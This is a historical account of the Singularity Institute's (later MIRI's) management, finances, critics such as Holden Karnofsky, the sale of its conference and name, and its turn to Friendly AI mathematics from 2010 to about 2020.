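GiveWell studies how much good charities do with their money and recommends some of them to donors. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund, co-founded it in 2007 and was one of its two executive directors. GiveWell concentrated on fields such as international aid, where researchers can count the people a program has helped, but its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. Between 2010 and 2012, Karnofsky examined the institute's ideas and management in more depth than any other outsider had in public.

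### Karnofsky's early doubts

Karnofsky began by reading the blogs and talking to Vassar. In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think giving to the institute was a good way to help. He planned to learn more and to attend that year's Singularity Summit.

In the comments, a reader asked how any charity that helps people alive today could compete with one that made human extinction even slightly less likely. Karnofsky accepted the point as worded but thought it fell far short of showing that donors should support the existing groups. It bothered him that the arguments for such groups would sound just as good whatever anyone learned about their staff and projects.

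Another commenter, Nick Beckstead, compared these donations to voting, which is not foolish even though one vote in some states has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small chances that he could estimate, but he could not put a number on the institute's chance of success. He called this a case of Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a scenario in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

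The February 2011 interview did not change Karnofsky's mind. He told the staff that he accepted several of their most controversial premises, including that a badly designed AI could threaten human survival and that building a Friendly one first would be astronomically valuable, but he doubted that they were the right team. He saw few impressive achievements, by which he meant things that many people attempt and few manage. He argued that if they had rare insights into AI, they should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better translation software. He thought that trying would also make them accountable to something other than their own intuitions.

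The staff replied that they had often changed course. They said the Flare programming language might have become impressive, but Yudkowsky had decided it solved the wrong problem. They were also wary of releasing knowledge that could help others build general AI before anyone could make it safe. The institute had not shown the same caution when it funded OpenCog.

The staff also said they had no immediate plans for using more money. In January 2012, Karnofsky was still citing the interview as a sign that the institute had no room for more funding. He wrote that its representatives had since told him otherwise, but had shown no interest in explaining what they would do with the money.

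Louie Helm, who ran the institute's fundraising, complained on LessWrong that calling this an interview with the institute was a lie. He thought Karnofsky had picked Jasen Murray, the head of the fellows program, because both men came from New York. According to Helm, Murray knew nothing useful, and nobody in charge had seen the notes before GiveWell published them. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom to meet and Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray. He said he had then sent the notes to Murray, Willey and Vassar and included their corrections. Helm thanked him and said he had not known this.

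The institute had no written strategy. Murray was an odd choice to explain its strategy, but the institute's president had chosen him.

Karnofsky had told the staff that a conversation with Jaan Tallinn might change his mind. The two men talked later in 2011 and made a transcript public. Karnofsky remained unpersuaded and used the exchange to develop arguments he published the next year. One was that people would probably have AI they could use as a powerful and fairly safe tool before software could dramatically improve itself. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the computer existed.

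### From intern to executive director

In early 2011, Luke Muehlhauser was living in Los Angeles and assumed he was not special enough to apply, even as an unpaid visiting fellow. He recalled in his video answers that Helm had to talk him into it over Skype. Muehlhauser arrived in April, and later wrote that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty".

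As one of his first projects, he spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone at the eleven-year-old institute on its first strategic plan, which the board approved. *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the announcement on LessWrong that August, gave special credit to Helm and Muehlhauser and presented the plan as part of an effort to be more open. The institute hired both men in September and made Muehlhauser executive director in November.

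Muehlhauser had no management experience. A LessWrong member asked whether it would look bad for a recent intern to run the institute. Muehlhauser answered that nobody there had to work their way up, and that the leadership put people where they could do the most good. Another member could think of only one established organization that would give so much control to someone with so little standing outside it. The appointment also took Muehlhauser away from research, and the institute had few researchers.

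### The argument about AI

In May 2012, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but the arguments were his own. He had shown a draft to Muehlhauser, who said that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this answer in the institute's favor.

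He first objected that even an AI built to the institute's standards would be extremely dangerous. The institute expected a powerful AI to have a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score, and to reshape the world to get the highest score it could. Friendly AI theory was supposed to supply a function that matched what people want. Karnofsky imagined that a hundred of the world's most capable experts had checked such a design and found no flaw. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He quoted a LessWrong member, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly.

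Karnofsky also thought the institute was ignoring a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Since nearly all existing software could run as a tool, he expected general AI could too, and that it might then help people work out how to build a safe agent.

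Finally, he doubted that theory developed so early would ever be relevant. Specialized AI might transform the world first, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent also made it helpful. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He therefore concluded that the institute's work would probably have no effect, but that if it did have one, it would increase the danger.

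Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in a post, which Muehlhauser summarized that July in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. Yudkowsky argued that a tool able to plan would need much the same internal model of the world as an agent, and would also have hidden dangers. Someone would still have to foresee how the mathematics would behave in practice, and the institute wanted to train people to do that. He also thought it unfair to blame the institute for not answering this particular proposal, because every critic had a different solution that they thought was obvious. Kurzweil's was to merge people with machines, and Goertzel and Hibbard each had their own.

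Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent, because agents would be more powerful. Karnofsky had already argued that anyone reckless enough to launch an untested agent would not slow down to apply the institute's theory, so the answer was security measures to stop such people. This is a good argument against relying on theory alone, but it also weakens the case for tools, since the same team would ignore advice to build a tool instead.

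Muehlhauser responded to the first objection by agreeing that Friendly AI was very hard and listing more ways it could go wrong, but he thought not attempting it would be worse. He responded to the charge of irrelevance by saying that the institute was not committed to one design for a machine thirty years away. It wanted experts who could judge, among other things, which research was likely to stay useful.

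This made the institute harder to refute but also harder to evaluate. Karnofsky wrote in September that an organization with a narrow task can set clear expectations, and outsiders can see whether it meets them. He added that if an organization will do whatever seems likely to reduce the risk from AI, donors have to trust its people, who need a more impressive record.

### The case against the organization

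Karnofsky had read most of what the institute had published without finding a clear answer to his objections. Since the institute aimed to raise awareness of the danger, he took its weak arguments as evidence against its competence. Muehlhauser admitted that the arguments were often vague. He quoted a reader who had tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Robin Hanson and ended up with very little, and said he felt the same way. He said this was because few people could do this research and would also accept a nonprofit's pay and give up a university career.

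The institute's supporters had pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive endorsers. Karnofsky found no public statement by either man backing its specific views, and after watching them speak at Summits he suspected that both disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil relied on openness and strong institutions for safety. They may have just liked the conference or ambitious technology. Emerson had said in 2006 that Yudkowsky's work was a main reason for Thiel's support, but Emerson was the institute's fundraiser. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them.

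Karnofsky also wanted the institute to set itself tests it could fail. He welcomed the strategic plan and the new monthly reports, but found their goals either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as more papers. Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would be a distraction and that nobody can quickly check a forecast about events thirty years away. He then weakened this excuse by praising the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford. He wrote that it worked on equally distant questions and had many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards.

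The institute's confidence in its own rationality bothered Karnofsky more. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but thought they didn't prove their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove the writer could play. He thought success in business, prestigious prizes or wealth would be better evidence. Muehlhauser answered that rationality, as psychologists measure it, predicts success only weakly. Karnofsky thought rationality strongly predicted success among people as well-off and educated as the institute's supporters. But Muehlhauser had already conceded much of the practical point by admitting that the leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running the institute and that he too had overestimated his own rationality.

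The institute existed to work on Friendly AI, but most of the staff's time seemed to go to blog posts, rationality training and popular books. Muehlhauser explained that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute first had to build a community where it could find them. His explanation fits the accounts, which show a much smaller income. It also means that people who gave for research had mostly been paying to attract other donors and future researchers.

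The 2009 theft came to 22 percent of that year's budget, which Karnofsky put at $541,080. He saw the theft as a major failure of hiring or financial controls and complained that the institute had never properly explained it in public. Muehlhauser called the concern justified and described the court judgments and new controls.

Some supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a gift, however weak the institute was. Karnofsky and the institute's leaders both rejected this argument as Pascal's Mugging, and Muehlhauser maintained that the chance was not tiny. The institute therefore could not dismiss complaints about its competence by pointing to the stakes.

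Karnofsky also warned donors about survivorship bias, or drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted. People who imagine what a new venture might achieve tend to think of organizations they have heard of, most of which are effective. He would therefore be extremely wary of a badly run group, even if he fully shared its aims and knew of no other group pursuing them.

#### Whether to stop giving

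Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute and thought that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating, although he would have left it some funding. He said donors who cared about human extinction could instead use a donor-advised fund, an account from which a sponsoring charity later makes grants on the donor's advice. Naming the fund after the cause would give people a reason to start better organizations.

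Muehlhauser objected that the sponsoring charity could legally ignore a donor's wishes. Karnofsky doubted that the large financial firms offering such accounts would do so, and Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed. Muehlhauser's better argument was that reforming the institute would probably be easier than replacing it, because it already had donors, a community and years of experience with a cause that sounded like science fiction. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky how likely it was that a suitable organization would appear within five or ten years if many donors took his advice. The advice depends heavily on the answer, because the money would fund no research until such an organization appeared.

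LessWrong readers gave Karnofsky's post 329 points and Muehlhauser's reply 69. When a member reposted the organizational criticisms as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, one reader commented that people on the site had been making the same criticisms for a long time. Another said he had often heard on the site that giving to the institute was a good idea, but that Karnofsky had greatly persuaded him otherwise.

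### Muehlhauser's reforms

Muehlhauser also responded to the May post with a list of what had changed since September 2011, when the institute hired him and Helm.

| Area | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan approved by the board |
| Reports to supporters | Very few | Monthly progress reports and public question sessions |
| Donor records | No database, or a badly broken one | A comprehensive database |
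| Supervision | Little direct management and no work logs | Regular meetings with the director, who read everyone's log |
| Project costs | Almost no detailed tracking, except for the 2011 Summit | Spreadsheets for major projects, with a summary for the board |
| Bookkeeping | Accountant's recommendations ignored | Advice from consultants and a search for a bookkeeper |

This was a new manager's account of his own success, so he had reason to make the earlier years look bad. But supporters could read the plan and the monthly reports for themselves, and Karnofsky acknowledged both. Muehlhauser said the list showed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of organization. He credited Amy Willey with earlier improvements, including monthly board meetings from February 2010 and monthly financial reports from December 2010.

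The institute still had no outside check on its accounts. One reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never donate to an organization without audited statements. Muehlhauser answered that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, but the institute would have to put its books in order before anyone could audit them. He was interviewing bookkeepers and offered to reserve gifts for an audit if donors asked. Yudkowsky thought an audit too expensive for a charity of this size and cited an IRS threshold of $2 million a year in donations. That threshold comes from California law, and the institute was well below it. For 2012, the institute obtained an accountant's review instead of an audit.

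### The book for beginners

Yudkowsky replied to Muehlhauser's list that the improvements could not have happened without more money than in previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that many of the changes had cost very little and that others had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as Goertzel's research or apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. He said that donor databases, strategic plans and proper bookkeeping were all in "Nonprofits for Dummies". When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said the institute had never asked them for advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", which was as harsh as anything Karnofsky had written, because the institute claimed to teach rationality.

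The exchange prompted David Gerard (2012), who had seen several struggling charities from the inside, to recommend the book on his blog in *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Yudkowsky replied that he had read the book in 2000, while founding the institute. Someone else remembered Anna Salamon reading beginners' guides to management and productivity when she ran the fellows program.

A lack of information is therefore a poor explanation. Yudkowsky's was more convincing. He wrote that he could not run the organization and had known it, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. Muehlhauser was willing to do routine work that his predecessors had neglected or never finished. Yudkowsky also clarified his point about money, which was that donors had kept the institute going long enough to find Muehlhauser and had allowed it to pay him before anyone knew he would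 become director.

### Why weak nonprofits linger

Gerard had a less flattering explanation for the institute's survival. He thought most groups that try to improve the world are incompetent and fail. Unlike a failing business, which closes, a failing charity can linger for years, producing occasional results and exhausting good people. Its members feel it has to continue because nobody else does the same work. It may even do harm by making it look as if the work is already being done. Gerard had seen this kind of struggle at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at a music association in Western Australia. He believed the institute had been in that condition for about ten years, kept alive only by rich fans such as Thiel.

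The institute's accounts partly support him. Gifts rose in the year after the theft and fell in 2011, when the institute produced its first strategic plan. Two years are weak evidence, but they show no sign that donors were rewarding good management. The donors were paying for safety decades in the future, so unlike customers who use what they buy, they could not tell from experience whether they were getting it.

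A nonprofit can be forced to close, and the institute's donors could have ended most of its work by not giving again. In 2002, one donor's gift kept Yudkowsky from having to look for other work. At the end of 2011, the institute had reserves for about four months. Reinhart had already warned in *SIAI* that the institute would have to cut services if donations fell sharply.

One of Gerard's own examples, the first attempt at a British branch of Wikimedia, folded before it became competent. He had also mostly seen charities that lasted, so his sample has the bias Karnofsky described. A LessWrong commenter guessed that the institute had been well below average among surviving nonprofits, but about average or slightly better among all nonprofits ever started. The commenter thought most weak nonprofits fold early because they never find a patron like Peter Thiel. On that view, a weak nonprofit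 needs a patient patron to survive, not just a lack of shareholders or customers.

The claim that nobody else was doing the work was also less true by 2012, when Bostrom's group at Oxford was concentrating on the risks of AI. Muehlhauser accepted that if a more effective and equally flexible organization appeared, the institute should probably close and try to transfer its donors and best people to it. But he did not think any such organization existed, and he and the board would have decided whether one did.

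### Academic standing

When Muehlhauser invited questions in November 2011, a LessWrong member using the name quartz wrote, in a question about rigor, that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research. This was one anonymous reader's impression, with no survey behind it, but Muehlhauser did not dispute it when he answered the question in his video. When he asked quartz to clarify, quartz said that within 15 years there should be a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI worthy of a place beside the standard works on computation and causality. Muehlhauser agreed that this would take much more research.

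The remark was too sweeping if taken literally. Bostrom said publicly that his Oxford group and the institute complemented each other, and the group had recently hired one of the institute's research associates. But Bostrom and his group were allies, and Karnofsky had looked for more independent opinions. He told the staff in February 2011 that the people best placed to judge their arguments mostly ignored them or shared his doubts.

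The institute's list of publications was short. In 2009, people connected with it presented four papers at two conferences on computing and philosophy, and Carl Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of them. Muehlhauser described the peer-reviewed output before September 2011 as very small. In May 2012 he expected more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all previous years combined. He was directing a dozen papers, and outside collaborators were putting in most of the hours.

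Muehlhauser also tried to make the institute's existing work easier for academics to judge. Yudkowsky had developed a theory of how an agent should make decisions, which the institute considered a major breakthrough, but nobody had written it up in a form specialists would recognize. Muehlhauser hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who had published respected papers on decision theory, to explain it for a leading journal. This was a sensible use of money, but it also showed how far the theory still was from ordinary academic review.

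The most impressive recognition came from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its 2009 edition spent three and a half pages on the risks of AI and Friendly AI, and discussed work by Yudkowsky and by Stephen Omohundro, another researcher associated with the institute. Muehlhauser called this more impressive than celebrity endorsements, and he was right that it introduced the subject to students who would never have come across LessWrong. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit, so the conference may have helped. But the discussion shows only that Russell and Norvig thought the question worth teaching, not that they endorsed the institute's answer or its ability to find one.

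Muehlhauser also credited the Summit with drawing in the philosopher David Chalmers, who published a long analysis of the Singularity and later a reply to his critics. Chalmers treated the idea of an intelligence explosion as a serious academic subject, although some scholars who responded thought other dangers were more important. Daniel Dennett, for example, worried more about people's dependence on the internet.

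## Sale of the conference and the new name, 2012 to 2013

At the start of 2012 the institute still ran a conference, taught rationality, supported LessWrong and did a little research. By April 2013 it had moved the teaching to a new charity, sold the conference along with its own name, and made mathematics its main work. These decisions greatly shrank an institute that Muehlhauser's earlier reforms had already made better organized.

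### The Center for Applied Rationality

The people who continued the rationality training after the 2011 camps at first worked inside the institute. According to Timelines, their project had provisional names such as "Rationality Group" until a progress report in May 2012 introduced the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Julia Galef of CFAR presented the center at that October's Summit and argued that the mental shortcuts people evolved often fail them in modern life, and that training could help.

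The institute raised money for both projects at once. In the summer of 2012 its supporters gave $150,000, which a group of backers matched. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told donors that their gifts would help finish launching CFAR and begin a larger research team. The institute's accounts for 2012 therefore mix the two, and MIRI later found many expenses and donations hard to separate.

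By January 2013, CFAR was a tax-exempt charity running entirely on its own funds, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*. Anna Salamon gave up her research post at the institute to become CFAR's executive director.

Rationality training had paying customers, unlike Friendly AI research. On its 2013 tax return, CFAR reported program revenue of $214,544, which covered 47 percent of its program costs of $458,470. That year it ran workshops and a week-long summer program for mathematically gifted high school students. It also completed a randomized controlled trial of its summer 2012 workshops, which was a much better test than the participants' accounts the institute had used to promote its 2011 minicamp.

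Karnofsky had complained that an institute devoted to Friendly AI spent most of its staff time on other things. After the split, donors could choose which organization to fund. Some who had supported the institute for its rationality work switched to CFAR, as both organizations had planned.

### What Singularity University bought

Singularity University was a school on a NASA research site in Silicon Valley that taught business and government leaders about fast-changing technologies, from robotics to biotechnology. Ray Kurzweil, its co-founder and chancellor, had helped start the Summit and had sat on the institute's board. In late 2011, around the time Muehlhauser became executive director, the school approached the institute about buying the Summit. The deal closed a year later.

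Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute would find a new name and help produce the Summit in some later years. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the word "Singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000, and that the change would prevent confusion between the two organizations.

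The institute had moved its website to singularity.org only that June, when talks with the buyer were presumably under way. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013 and opened another website in February. The singularity.org address redirected visitors to MIRI until at least early July, and Singularity University was using the address by August.

Neither side announced a price. ProPublica lists $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, without naming the assets. The 2012 sum almost certainly came from selling the Summit and the brand, since the deal closed that December and the institute is unlikely to have owned anything else worth so much.

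The 2013 sum is less certain. It may have been a second payment, since it was about as large as the first and the domain changed hands that summer. It may instead have been a gain in the value of XRP, a cryptocurrency that the programmer Jed McCaleb gave MIRI around the end of the year. MIRI valued the gift at $525,000. By late March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of the XRP for roughly $227,000, which implies that the whole gift had gained about $383,000, close to the figure on the return. But a tax return should count only gains from completed sales, and the sales up to March would have produced only about $96,000. A second payment is the simpler explanation, so the price was probably $698,130, though it could have been as low as $332,324.

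Either price was good for a conference that barely made a profit. Two-day tickets cost $635 in August 2012, compared with $50 in 2007. The Summit brought in $295,086 in 2012. If the institute kept 10 percent of that income after costs, the lower sale price equaled eleven years of profit. Muehlhauser gave much of the credit to Vassar and called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit".

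### Where the money came from

The institute had ended 2011 with less than four months of reserve. Two years later it had almost two years' worth.

| Year | Income | Gifts | Program revenue | Asset sales | Spending | Net assets at year-end | Months of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $955,744 | $430,443 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | 12.9 |
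| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | 22.5 |

The next table lists the items that changed the institute's annual result from the small deficit of 2011. A plus sign means the item improved the result, so higher spending has a minus sign.

| Item | 2012 compared with 2011 | 2013 compared with 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | +$341,844 | +$665,208 |
| Asset sales | +$332,324 | +$365,806 |
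| Program revenue | +$12,952 | −$280,931 |
| Other income | +$470 | +$25,944 |
| Spending | −$358,355 | +$253,651 |
| Total | +$329,235 | +$1,029,678 |

Gifts rose by half in 2012, but the institute spent all of the increase and slightly more. Without the asset sale, it would have run a deficit of $12,477. Most of the rise in reserves that year, measured in months of spending, came from lower spending in 2013. At the 2012 rate, the same money would have lasted 6.9 months instead of 12.9.

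Spending then fell by 47 percent in 2013, though much of the cost had only moved elsewhere. The sale of the Summit, which had cost nearly as much as it earned, explains a little under half of the drop, and CFAR's departure explains much of the rest. MIRI's spending and CFAR's program costs came to about $1.16 million in 2013, some 14 percent more than the institute had spent on everything except the Summit in 2012, but MIRI no longer had to raise the money for both charities.

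Gifts made the largest difference in 2013, and the largest was McCaleb's. Timelines dates it to about January 2014, but MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counts it among the donations of 2013. Without it, gifts that year would have been about $804,000, a fifth less than in 2012. MIRI's own comparison, which runs from March to February, shows growth of about 75 percent, or roughly 16 percent without McCaleb's gift. The difference probably comes from donations that arrived in January and February 2014, after a winter drive in which Peter Thiel offered up to $250,000 in matching funds. *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* describes a three-to-one match for new large donors.

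Ordinary fundraising was still difficult. The institute extended its winter 2012 drive, which had a target of $115,000, from 5 January to 20 January, and had raised $93,000 by 9 January. MIRI (2013) announced that it had raised $400,000 in the following summer's drive, the most in its history, though it reached the target only at the last minute.

The new reserve was also less secure than it looked from the totals. Most of the money from the Summit went into a fund for Friendly AI researchers that the institute did not plan to use for daily operations. If it set aside the whole $332,324, the rest of its net assets at the end of 2012 would have covered 7.2 months of expenses. At the end of 2013, MIRI had more than the full year's reserve that Reinhart had recommended. Without either year's asset sales it would have had 13.7 months, and without McCaleb's gift as well, only seven.

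### The turn to mathematics

Muehlhauser explained the change in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). For twelve years, he wrote, the institute had mostly built a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs. It now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". In an April 2013 strategy update, MIRI said it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

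The institute had already tried out the new approach in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz spent a week at the Berkeley office on a single problem, mainly to learn how large a research team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The four estimated that their result was worth one to three papers. Barasz, who worked at Google, was one of the eight donors who backed that winter's matching drive.

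The problem was how a system can reason about itself. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express a sentence that asserted its own falsehood. The November group used probabilities instead of true and false. In their approach, a sentence can assert that its own probability is below one half. If the system gave the sentence a lower probability than one half, it would recognize this and have to be certain that the sentence was true. If it gave a higher one, it would have to be certain that the sentence was false. The only consistent probability is exactly one half, with the system unsure whether its own figure is above or below that. Such a system can describe its own beliefs almost perfectly, which Tarski's theorem rules out for truth.

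This became the core of the paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Because of its success, MIRI held five more workshops in 2013 and reviewed them at the end of the year.

| Workshop | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| April, three weeks | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | Progress on self-description, self-modifying systems and cooperation between programs |
| July, one week | 8 | Less progress per day; one main result, which a participant described in a blog post |
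| September, one week | 11 | Work on decision theory, including new test problems |
| November, one week | 11 | Ideas about self-reflective systems that fed into the December workshop |
| December, one week | 13 | Seven technical reports |

Self-modification was the problem closest to the institute's original idea of a seed AI. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and it is designing a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The AI could build a successor that uses weaker mathematics than its own, but after many rounds of self-improvement its successors would have little mathematics left. Yudkowsky brought a draft on this obstacle to the April workshop,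 revised it heavily and published it with Herreshoff in June.

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire and his co-authors used the same theorem to reach a more encouraging result. They studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. Their players were programs that could read each other's code. Löb's theorem shows that if each program cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will, both find the proof and cooperate, rather than waiting forever for the other to commit.

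Outsiders could check this work, unlike most of the institute's earlier writing, because a mathematician can judge whether a proof is correct without having an opinion about the Singularity. But correct proofs did not resolve Karnofsky's doubt about the work's relevance. Nobody was building an AI that acted only on proofs, and the theory might never apply to the machines people built.

### Who came and who stayed

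Thirty-five researchers attended the 2013 workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a university post of assistant professor or higher, and almost all were under 30. Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend future workshops. By the end of the year it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with the organization, so the workshops reached some people whom LessWrong had not.

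Bill Hibbard, a longtime critic who had attacked the institute's Friendly AI guidelines in 2003, won its $1,000 prize in 2012 for a paper on avoiding unintended behavior in AI. The institute then made him a research associate.

Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined. His list for 2000 to 2012 makes this easier to believe, since it consists of a few nontechnical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. He added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those years than MIRI made in 2013. Nobody outside MIRI could check this, and a donor might reasonably have asked why so much of the work was still unpublished.

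Muehlhauser acknowledged that the workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped and that they needed more experienced people. Leading researchers often told him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they were willing to make.

The workshops did produce recruits. MIRI expected to hire two of the 2013 participants in the first half of 2014. Nate Soares, who had been working at Google, was among its new employees that March. He had taught himself the necessary mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended courses and attended his first workshop in December. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna who had worked on the problem of self-modifying systems, later became a research fellow. By April 2014, MIRI had three full-time Friendly AI researchers.

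Meanwhile, most of the people who had run its public programs had left.

| Person | Position | Departure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Salamon | Research fellow | 2012 | Became executive director of CFAR |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer and Summit organizer | End of 2012 | Moved to Michigan after marrying; the Summit had also been sold |
| Michael Anissimov | Media director | January 2013 | Timelines gives none, but MIRI was cutting back on publicity |
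| Ioven Fables | Executive assistant | March 2013 | MIRI's needs changed as it turned to research |

At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. The other four were Muehlhauser, his deputy Louie Helm, Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer. Muehlhauser defended this balance, arguing that managers were easier to find than Friendly AI researchers, so MIRI should hire enough of them to keep the researchers free of administration. MIRI had also won an exemption from the annual limit on US work visas for skilled foreigners, which helped it bring Bourgon and Vermeer to Berkeley and made it easier to recruit mathematicians from abroad.

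Volunteers had done much of the institute's work in 2004, but they now did little of it. Although more than 450 had signed up on a special website, together they worked only about 25 hours a month in 2013. MIRI paid contractors for more than 2,500 hours of work that year.

### What the institute gave up

Losing the Summit's small profit mattered little to the Singularity Institute, but the publicity was harder to replace. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at about 1,000 and listed coverage in *TIME*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*, among others. The institute also lost a regular way to meet well-known scientists.

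But much of this attention had gone to the Singularity in general. Joshua Fox, one of the institute's research associates, praised the sale, saying the conference had always been "off-topic" for the institute and suited its buyer better. Karnofsky had suspected the same of the conference's famous speakers. The publicity may also have already reached many of the people it would ever reach. Supporters who spent $635 on a ticket sometimes donated less as a result.

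The institute was too optimistic in hoping that the Summit was in good hands. Singularity University planned to expand the event to cover energy, medicine, design and other subjects from its courses, and according to Timelines it did not continue the original tradition. By selling, the institute lost control over whether the conference survived in a form useful to it. It could have kept the Summit and hired someone to replace Willey, but its small staff would have had to spend a good part of each year on an event that paid for little else.

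More seriously, the sale left the institute more dependent on gifts, which made up 70 percent of its income in 2011 and, excluding asset sales, 98 percent in 2013. McCaleb, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn gave $875,000 between March 2013 and February 2014, about 56 percent of the cash and cryptocurrency MIRI received from donors in that period. MIRI had no plans for another conference and no other brand to sell. It began applying for grants in late 2013 but had received no grant money by April 2014.

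## The institute and its influence after 2013

From 2014 to 2024, MIRI always had at least thirteen months of expenses in reserve, compared with less than four at the end of 2011. Its income was much larger but less regular than before, because much of it came from a few multi-year grants and from donors whose cryptocurrency had suddenly become valuable.

### After Thiel

Jed McCaleb's gift of XRP, around the beginning of 2014, was the first large cryptocurrency donation to MIRI. A charity that accepts cryptocurrency risks the price falling before it sells. MIRI's first sales of the XRP made a profit, but ProPublica lists a net loss of $129,329 on asset sales for 2014, so MIRI probably sold more XRP after the price had dropped.

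Peter Thiel, the institute's most important donor for almost a decade, stopped giving in about 2015. Timelines gives no reason. MIRI credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in all and now lists it as a past contributor.

The institute would have had to shrink quickly if it had lost Thiel in 2011, but in 2015 its gifts rose by 28 percent. Soares (2015) announced in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that 263 donors had given $631,957, an average of about $2,400 each. The total was the most MIRI had raised in one drive, and it made up 40 percent of the year's gifts. The average may hide a few large gifts, but the drive came closer than the institute usually had to the broad base of support that Reinhart had expected to find in its early tax returns.

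### Karnofsky changes his mind

Luke Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, had advised donors three years earlier not to support the institute. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Karnofsky said in September 2016 that he had changed his view of the danger. He had once wondered why so few people with relevant expertise worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and had guessed that they had good reasons but did not bother to argue with groups like the institute. He thought one of those reasons was probably his own distinction between tools and agents. He gave up this guess after getting to know AI researchers, seeing the response to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and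 hearing reports of a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no established field had the expertise he had been deferring to.

This change did not require him to think more highly of MIRI's research, and Open Philanthropy stated its doubts when it made its first grant. Timelines records four grants.

| Date | Grant | Reasons and funding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Awarded "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed" |
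| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | An outside machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's papers |
| February 2019 | $2,112,500 over two years | A committee on effective altruism grants chose the amount |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The same committee chose the amount; Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, supplied $1.46 million |

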